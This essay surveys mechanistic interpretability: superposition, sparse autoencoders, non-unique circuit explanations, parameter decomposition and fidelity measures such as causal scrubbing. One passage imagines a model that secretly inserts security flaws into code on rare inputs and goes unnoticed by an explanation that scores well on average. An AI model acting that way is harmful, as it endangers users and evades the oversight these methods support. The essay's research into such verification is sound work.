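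An important difference between the weights and a DNA sequence is that different lists of weights can describe the same computation. The neuron in the earlier example has the weights 2 and −4 and turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 2. When the next neuron multiplies this result by 5, it gets 10. If we double the first neuron's weights to 4 and −8 and halve the next neuron's weight to 2.5, the first neuron passes on 4 and the product is still 10. The two sets of weights give matching results for any other inputs too. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged.

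The order of bases in DNA reflects which ones are chemically joined, but the order of neurons within a layer is only a convention. An explanation of what a network computes should hold whichever order the neurons are listed in, so it can't just be one of those lists.

### What a complete map of a chip left unexplained

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much they could learn from a complete parts list for a machine that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of the chip's transistors (electronic switches) and their connections. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

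Jonas and Kording then applied standard methods from neuroscience. In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A naive researcher might call one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor", which Jonas and Kording consider grossly misleading because the transistors belong to simple devices, such as adders, that are not specific to any game.

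Recording the transistors' activity was also unhelpful. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness.

A student of electrical engineering would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the neuroscience methods recovered this hierarchy, although the data contained everything needed to simulate the chip.

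The experiment is better evidence against those methods than against the value of a parts list. Jonas and Kording recorded only three games starting up, and they thought making the chip repeat a single operation might have taught them more. They also suggested that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to look for an adder directly. But the chip's designers had planned its adders before anyone made the transistors. Nobody plans the internal organisation of a trained network, so researchers have to discover what its larger parts are and can't check their answer against a blueprint.

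### Why neurons seemed to be the wrong unit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Neurons are the obvious parts to try, since a network's design fixes their number, but many have more than one meaning. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Whole layers don't work well either, because some representations seem to span several layers. Cammarata's recent figures suggest that neurons may be easier to interpret than this account implies, though his definition of a single meaning is disputed.

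A small example shows how superposition, the storage of features as overlapping combinations of neurons, produces these mixed meanings. Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, but has only two activations to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

```
A = ( 1,    0   )
B = (−0.5,  0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

To detect a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The detector for A gets 1. The detectors for B and C each get −0.5, which they replace with zero, so the network correctly identifies A.

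If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and their detectors each give only about half the correct value. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and the network loses all three. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. It also makes individual activations hard to interpret, since the first one here helps represent all three features.

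This arrangement makes it hard to tell how many features a network has. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Researchers know exactly how many activations a layer has, but this puts no useful limit on its number of features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

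A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the network for one input. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each entry in its dictionary is present:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. Most of the numbers in f should therefore be zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the entries that remain:

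x̂ = Df + d

Each column of D is the direction of one entry, and d is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these values to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes the number or strength of active entries. The constant λ determines how much error researchers accept in exchange for fewer active entries. Some versions add a third term to bring unused entries back into use. After training, people or language models read the passages that activate each entry and write a label for it.

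In October 2023, Anthropic reported that this approach had worked on a very small language model, where it found features for uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations. The company applied it to a much larger model in its 2024 study. In Anthropic's analogy, neurons combine to make features as letters combine to make words, and features combine to make a model's internal state as words combine to make a sentence. Two good dictionaries of features can differ greatly in size, as two good dictionaries of English can, and the researchers choose the number of entries before training begins.

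### Does a larger dictionary find more features?

A larger dictionary can have more entries without containing any new information. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can list them separately and describe a blue square by using "blue" and "square" together. A dictionary with nine entries can list every combination. If both rebuild the activations perfectly and S counts the active entries, the loss for each coloured shape is 2λ with the smaller dictionary and λ with the larger one. Training therefore favours the combinations when there is room for them. With ten colours and ten shapes, a network would appear to have either 20 features or 100, depending on the dictionary.

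*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why dictionary entries may not be basic units. It also cites an earlier case from Anthropic's research, in which one dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64.

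Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided further). To see whether autoencoders find such a set, they trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They also tested two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

The first test for completeness was to move entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an added entry reduced the error in the rebuilt activations, it contained information the smaller dictionary had missed. If it increased the error, the smaller dictionary already contained something similar. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so entries were classified by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller dictionary.

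A comparison of the 768-entry dictionary with a 1,536-entry one found that 657 entries in the larger dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. The other 879 resembled entries the smaller dictionary already had. The larger dictionary therefore found new features, but it also split or combined old ones, so its size is a poor guide to how much more of the network it describes.

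To test whether the entries in a 49,152-entry dictionary could be split into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the entries' directions. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

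Together, these parts only approximate the original directions, accounting for 55% of their variation, so "Einstein" may include something the listed parts leave out. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not test the largest dictionaries. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, but doubt that larger autoencoders will find them, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

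Finding a property in the activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it as a unit. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image network with a detector for dog heads. The layers before it detect snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher could combine those signals to identify dogs very accurately and wrongly conclude that the network already had a dog detector in those layers.

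### How many features remain unfound?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet had exactly a billion, Anthropic would have found about 3% of them. But nobody can measure how many features a network has, whereas biologists could estimate the size of a genome by weighing the DNA in a cell.

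In principle, researchers could estimate the total number of features by training many dictionaries on one network and counting how often the same feature turned up. Geneticists used repeats in the same way to estimate the total for the microbes in a soil sample.

Geneticists could recognise a repeated sequence by its matching letters, but interpretability researchers have to decide how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature. Leask and colleagues used preliminary tests to choose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, on a scale where 1 means identical. A different threshold would change the number of repeats, and therefore the estimated total. Feature splitting makes repeats even harder to count, because an entry for base64 might count as the same feature as each of its three replacements, or as none of them.

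### Can one network have many correct explanations?

Circuits may not avoid these problems either. Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit produces a behaviour, but more than one circuit can pass the same test. Amodei describes a circuit that connects a feature for Dallas to one for Texas and then, when the question is about a capital, to one for Austin. He expects models to contain millions of circuits.

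Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. The team listed every possible circuit in it, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

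They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. A circuit can compute XOR from simpler gates in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. In total, they found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

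The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for each in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of neurons in each layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

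These counts make the explanations look more different than they are. A network with six internal neurons can't contain 85 separate circuits, so many must share most of their connections. Running a circuit alone shows only that it can do the job, and the full network might use several overlapping circuits at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test could require researchers to justify leaving out the rest of the network. But they found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

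It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models. When the team trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Large models perform a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations in the same way. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

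Some researchers may not need a unique explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Two different explanations could do this equally well. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, and use whichever is more convenient. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but researchers who adopt it give up the single correct answer that let geneticists check each other's work.

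Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a partial solution in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They test whether two networks work in the same way without having to describe how either one works. Their method alters parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on a task, then checks whether the two networks' activations are as similar to each other as they are to those of the altered versions.

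They tried it on networks built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The method separated networks that sort the list from networks that count duplicates. On a simple language task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 between models in the GPT-2 family and 0.92 between models in the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between models from different families. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. If the method proves reliable, researchers could apply an explanation of a small model to a larger one, though they would still have to explain the small model first.

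### Could researchers divide up the weights instead?

Sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition divides up its weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding simple components that add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, which can be split into simpler ones:

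```
3  1       2  2        1  −1
1  3   =   2  2   +   −1   1
```

The first component on the right responds only to the sum of the layer's two inputs, and the second only to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the original table gives 4 and 4. The first component also gives 4 and 4, while the second gives 0 and 0, so only the first is needed to explain what the layer does with these inputs.

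An earlier version of the method does something similar for a whole network. It picks the components that matter most for an input, adds them together and runs the network again using the sum as its weights. Training adjusts the components so that the output matches the original, the components stay simple, and the full set adds up to the original weights.

The components have to account for all the weights, so researchers have a fixed total to work towards, as geneticists did. They can calculate exactly how much of each weight their components leave out. This is an advantage over features, because nobody knows how many features there are in total.

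But adding up to the right total does not determine what the components are. The table above could also be split by columns:

```
3  1       3  0       0  1
1  3   =   1  0   +   0  3
```

This split is more economical if one of the two inputs is usually zero, because then only one component is active. The first split is more economical if the inputs are usually equal. The best components therefore depend on the inputs the network receives as well as its weights. Researchers also have to decide how to balance using few components against keeping each one simple.

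*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to language models. A component that spans a whole model would take as much memory as the model, so the method first divides each table of weights into smaller subcomponents. It chooses these by their effects on later parts of the network, then groups them into full components. This makes the method practical for larger models, but the number of components could still depend on how researchers group the subcomponents.

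### Is there a simpler description to find?

Even if current methods disagree, there may be a simpler description that they have missed. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, argued this in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Bushnaq considered most published interpretability research very poor, but thought good interpretability research was quite feasible. He compared looking for the meaning of a neuron to asking which transistor in a laptop's processor belongs to the Safari web browser. He thought researchers should instead look for a general way to translate the activity of the network's parts into something like program code.

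Bushnaq expects such a translation mainly because networks work on examples outside their training data. A network with more weights than training examples could in principle memorise every example and fail on anything new. He argues that if such a network succeeds on new examples, it must be using an algorithm with a shorter description than its weights.

Large language models usually train on more pieces of text than they have weights, so this version of the argument does not apply to them directly. Bushnaq's second version might. Many different sets of weights compute the same thing, as in the example where doubling one neuron's weights and halving the next one's made no difference. A network whose weights can change in this way without affecting what it computes is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests.

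Segerie objected that some knowledge may have no short description. Chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and a chess program might do the same. Bushnaq agreed that networks store many facts, but thought researchers could treat these as a database and concentrate on the algorithm that uses it. This seems right for isolated facts, though it assumes that researchers can separate the database from the algorithm.

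The argument gives a good reason to keep looking for better units, but it doesn't provide an endpoint. A description much shorter than 671 billion weights could still be too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers might find an excellent explanation without knowing whether a simpler one exists.

Olah hopes that features will turn out to be organised, so that nobody has to study a billion of them separately. Some language models appear to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. If a model had one for each of 10,000 words in 50 languages, researchers could describe all 500,000 with a single rule. He also hopes that many features recur in different models, which would let researchers reuse much of their work. He describes these ideas as extremely speculative. Most of his examples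 come from image networks, because superposition makes such patterns harder to find in language models.

Christopher Potts (2025) gives a more general reason for optimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Engineers design a network's architecture and training, but training determines the weights. His point that networks are closed is stronger. Unlike the effects of a piece of DNA, a network's calculations depend only on its weights and input, and researchers can repeat them exactly.

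Researchers can also try any input they like, but there are too many to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are 20 pieces long, so any test of an explanation can cover only a tiny sample.

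## Could a measure of fidelity serve as interpretability's error standard?

A measure of fidelity could form only part of an error standard for interpretability. To measure fidelity, researchers replace part of a network with their explanation of that part and check how much of the network's performance remains. They can do this without first agreeing whether the right units are neurons, features or something else. But the score depends on which inputs they use and how they remove the original part. A copy of the network also scores perfectly without explaining anything, so researchers would need a second standard for how simple an explanation must be.

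### Replacing part of a network with its explanation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for substitution in 2021 in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's request for research proposals. He thought the field's main problem was that researchers almost never understood even a small piece of a network well. He argued that replacing a piece without making the network worse would be much stronger evidence than they had for anything else they thought they knew about neural networks.

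His main example was an experiment on curve detectors, neurons in an image network that respond to curved lines. The researchers replaced these neurons with a curve-detection algorithm whose weights they had set by hand. Setting the original neurons' activations to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and the handwritten version recovered about half of that loss.

Christiano found this exciting but had several reservations. The sample was so small that the result could partly be noise. Setting neurons to zero might also do much more harm than training a network without them from the start, in which case even a crude imitation might recover half the loss. He would have learned much more from a replacement that worked as well as the original. He also suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest parts of a network to explain.

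For language models, researchers usually apply the test to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. The fraction of loss recovered is

(L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L_original is the loss of the intact model, L_ablated is the loss with the part removed, and L_replaced is the loss with the explanation in its place. An explanation scores 0 if it is no better than removing the part, and 1 if it fully restores the model's performance.

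Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 3.0, that removing the part raises this to 8.0, and that the explanation brings it back down to 3.1. The score is

(8.0 − 3.1) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.9 / 5.0 = 98%

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the ablation left the model barely able to predict text. At a loss of 8.0, the model typically gives the correct piece of text a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and almost any sensible replacement would do better. The remaining 0.1 gap in loss may also be hard to close. If developers need ten times as much computing power to lower a model's loss from 3.1 to 3.0, the model with the explanation inside it performs like one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

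*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries, trained on one layer of GPT-4. When the researchers replaced that layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The researchers preferred the comparison with computing power because the baseline for loss recovered, setting the activations to zero, does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score well.

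They had also replaced the activations at only one place in the network. To test an account of the whole model, researchers would have to make substitutions throughout it, and errors in early layers would affect later ones. Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, but for any fixed number of active entries, the best-fitting curves levelled off above zero, possibly because activations contain some unstructured noise that a sparse dictionary cannot describe efficiently.

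In this test, GPT-4 ran on the numbers that the autoencoder produced, so the score would have been the same if every dictionary entry had been mislabeled. Gao and colleagues describe a misleading label that got a high score from the method OpenAI had used in 2023 to explain GPT-2's neurons. The feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label covered every use of "stop", so it correctly predicted where the feature was active but also predicted activity in many places where there was none.

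### Can researchers test what an explanation claims?

To test an interpretation and not just a reconstruction, researchers have to work out what the interpretation predicts. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, offers a general way to do this. Researchers state which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each part represents. If they are right, the network should perform as well as before when they swap activations between inputs that their hypothesis treats as equivalent.

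For example, suppose a small network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and nothing else matters. If so, A should give the same answer for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researcher can therefore run the network on the first input but give D the activation that A produced for the second input. The third number should not matter, so the researcher can take it from any input.

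Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits. It works backwards from the output and chooses each replacement at random from those permitted. If A actually passes on the size of the first number, and D uses that information, the swaps will make some of the network's answers wrong.

The Redwood team tried this on a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They thought three attention heads passed the important information to the output. Two checked that the string started with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of open and closed ones. The third checked that the nesting depth never fell below zero. The team then added details about how the heads got this information.

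| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---:|
| Three heads, with details of the first two | 88% |
| Three heads, with details of the third | 84% |
| Three heads, with all the details | 72% |

Performance fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and so has more chances to be wrong. A vague explanation can therefore score better than a detailed, more informative one.

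Language models often perform induction, which means that if they have seen A followed by B, they predict B the next time they see A. The method also showed that the usual explanation of this behavior recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. The team raised this to 86% by adding details to the explanation, such as allowing the model to compare three consecutive pieces of text instead of one.

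A few months later, one author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but they could not tell whether a lower score meant that an explanation lacked only minor details or that it was too incomplete to help make advanced AI safe.

Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, later said the main contribution was negative results, which had led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability. He still thought causal scrubbing was the most reasonable measure of how much researchers had explained. But he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. He suspected that one reason few people used the method was that it made their explanations look bad.

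Even a high score would not prove that a hypothesis was right. If two properties always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one the network uses. It can also give a higher score to a hypothesis that leaves something out. Some parts of a network suppress a rule of thumb in cases where the rule fails. On inputs where the rule works, those parts only make the network perform worse, so researchers who ignore them may overestimate how much they have explained.

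### How can a circuit be faithful but incomplete?

Other researchers have tested circuits by removing everything else. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John's name appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

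The team measured the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gave the correct name and the probability it gave the other name. The full model averaged 3.56, so it typically gave Mary about 35 times the probability of John. The team then applied three tests to the circuit.

To test *faithfulness*, the team checked whether the circuit could do the task without the other heads. They replaced the output of those heads with their average output on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Because the scale is logarithmic, the typical ratio fell from about 35 to about 22.

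A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Either circuit passes the faithfulness test perfectly, although it is only half of what the model uses. To detect such omissions, the team added a test of *completeness*, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. If C is the circuit, M the model, K the set of removed heads and F the average score, the difference is

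|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every choice of K. In the example, removing the first circuit leaves nothing of C, while M still works.

GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When the team removed all the heads that normally copied the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to its circuit.

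The team could not test every possible set of heads K, since 26 heads can be combined in about 67 million ways. When they removed random sets, or whole groups of heads with the same function, the circuit and the model remained similar. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit was therefore a good approximation of the intact model but could be a very poor one after heads were removed.

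The last test, *minimality*, was whether each head is needed. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original in some setting, so none was irrelevant. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone would have given the team no reason to include those heads.

These scores apply only to the attention heads. The team left GPT-2's other layers intact, and the model could not do the task when they removed all of those layers except the first. Still, the circuit helped them predict a failure. Because the model finds the right name partly by noticing which one is repeated, they added a sentence that repeated Mary's name. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. This is good evidence that they found part of the real mechanism, though they admit that someone could have discovered the weakness without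 the circuit.

In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned similar criteria into formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Such tests make results easier to compare, but researchers still have to decide which inputs to test and how good a circuit must be.

### From attribution graphs to simpler networks

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers extended the search for circuits to the company's released models. They replaced some of a model's internal calculations with dictionary features and drew attribution graphs, which trace how the features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. Such a graph can show mechanisms like Amodei's example of a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

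A good graph for one prompt may not apply to the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that the connections between features are too noisy to use across all prompts, so researchers have to draw a new graph each time. The graphs also do not fully explain what determines which words attention heads use. The features can hide complicated, unexplained calculations, so a simple graph may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features.

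Gao and colleagues instead trained networks to be easier to explain. At each step of training, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the network had to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it.

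For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation across the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network made performance on the task much worse.

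The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

Another circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. It detects open brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the lists are nested. The team predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers could not have learned of this weakness from the circuit's fidelity score on the original task.

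These explanations are unusually detailed, but they cover very little. The team picked three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit would probably have been hard to find without knowing the task in advance, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In more complicated tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other things.

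Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the team does not expect to build or fully explain the most capable models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and applied the translated change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. This suggests the two networks represent quotation marks in related ways, though the team calls the results preliminary.

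Researchers have since moved from explaining circuits to explaining single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks. If this holds up, researchers could count explained weights against a known total. That would be close to the genome project's measure of coverage, but it would work only for networks trained to be sparse.

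### Why is fidelity unlike one error in 10,000 bases?

A fidelity score is an average over inputs that researchers have selected, whereas a base in the reference sequence is right or wrong however it is used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how scores varied with the inputs in tests of the Mary-and-John task. A circuit found automatically from sentences about two people scored 0.07 on sentences of that type, −0.41 on sentences with added filler, and −0.62 on sentences about three people (higher is better). This circuit was poor even on its own type of sentence, so the result does not show how well a good explanation would transfer. It does show that a score for one kind of sentence can be a poor guide to others that a person would consider almost the same.

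An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. The earlier model's loss was 3.0 intact and 8.0 after ablation. Suppose an explanation reproduces its behaviour exactly except on one input in 10,000, where the model inserts a security flaw into the code it writes and the explanation omits this. Even if the loss on those inputs is 5 points higher, the average loss rises by only 0.0005, and the explanation scores 99.99%. It would meet a standard of one error in 10,000 while missing the behaviour that safety researchers most needed to know about.

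The genome project had a milder version of this problem, because a deletion of 5,000 bases counted as one error. But geneticists knew roughly how long the sequence should be and could search for missing pieces separately. Interpretability researchers have no list of the behaviours they have yet to explain. Christiano worried that as models grow, their most interpretable parts become easier to understand while their least interpretable parts become harder. In that case, an average score could improve even as the parts that matter most for safety became harder to understand.

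The score also depends on what researchers substitute for the part they remove. In this table, the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the explanation is equally accurate in every row.

| Loss after ablation | Loss with the explanation | Fraction recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.0 | 3.1 | 98% |
| 4.0 | 3.1 | 90% |
| 3.2 | 3.1 | 50% |

Setting activations to zero can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Replacing them with their average usually disrupts the network less, but that average may also never occur in normal use. Redwood Research prefers activations from other inputs, which are realistic but carry no information about the current input. OpenAI's comparison with training compute avoids choosing a replacement because it needs no ablated model, but it is still an average over inputs.

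Networks can also compensate for parts that researchers remove, as GPT-2 did with its backup heads. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the amount of compensation varies with the input. They compare this to an experiment on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one part of the brain disrupts the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same part recover. The effect of removing a part therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on what the part normally does. Geneticists could simply count wrong bases, since correcting one does not make another wrong, but the effects of removing parts of a network do not add up this way.

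### How simple does an explanation have to be?

A perfect copy of a network recovers 100% of the loss by definition, but it doesn't explain the network. Genome sequencing is different because a perfect copy of a genome's sequence is a finished sequence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability's goal as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. A standard would therefore need to limit an explanation's complexity as well as its errors.

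Sparse autoencoders can go wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible set of activations. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly with one active entry at a time, but we would learn nothing from it about how they are organised.

In the study of sparse networks, the OpenAI team measured simplicity by counting a circuit's connections. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so their results form a curve with no natural stopping point. They had to choose the target loss of 0.15, and a stricter target would have produced larger circuits. They also acknowledge that people may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small.

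Having to choose a threshold need not rule out a standard. The genome project also chose its error rate, but it based the figure on what researchers would need the sequence for. Interpretability researchers could do the same. To rule out a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million, they would need an explanation that was reliable on inputs that rare, but to correct a common mistake they could accept a much less accurate one. An explanation that met such a threshold would be good enough for a particular purpose, but most of the model could remain unexplained.

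### Do researchers need an exact standard?

Leo Gao, first author on both OpenAI papers, argues that researchers can make progress without a precise definition of full understanding. He points out that AI developers have no precise definition of artificial general intelligence either, yet their models have improved very quickly on the measures they do have. He thinks interpretability can advance the same way, with researchers adopting stricter tests as they learn to pass the existing ones.

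For features, he suggests replacing a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts. This would test the labels, which the GPT-4 experiment did not. For circuits, he suggests causal scrubbing or a stronger successor. His team used a weaker test for its sparse networks, and its paper says full confidence in the circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing.

Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. He sees this as a reason to use weaker metrics for now, because a test that everything fails cannot show which methods are improving. Researchers also have little incentive to be strict, since a better explanation tested strictly may get a less impressive score than a worse one tested leniently. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

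Gao's argument is a good defence of measuring progress. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is a real improvement, even if nobody knows how small a circuit ought to be. But AI developers can keep improving their models without declaring them finished, while the genome project needed its standard so that the sequencing centres could stop. His approach gives interpretability researchers no comparable stopping point.

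One commenter on Gao's argument questioned whether full understanding was attainable. To be certain of an answer about a model, researchers would have to account for the whole model, because an unexamined part could invalidate the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because of complications such as attention heads that take over when others fail.

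## Has any neural network been completely explained?

Researchers claim to have completely explained only a few very small networks, and the claims depend on what they count as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, thinks it fully understands a network with 10 weights and more or less understands one with 32, but it has failed to explain one with 432. Other researchers describe a network that adds numbers, with more than 200,000 weights, as fully reverse-engineered, but they do not explain how its neurons do their part of the computation. If anyone can define a complete explanation of a network, it should be possible first for networks like these, because their tasks have known right answers and researchers can often test every input.

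### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known case is a network that does modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 makes 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to do this with a limit of 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs their modular sum, which is in the same range. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so the team could train it on 30% of them and test it on all the others. Their main network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Based on its dimensions, it has about 227,000 weights.

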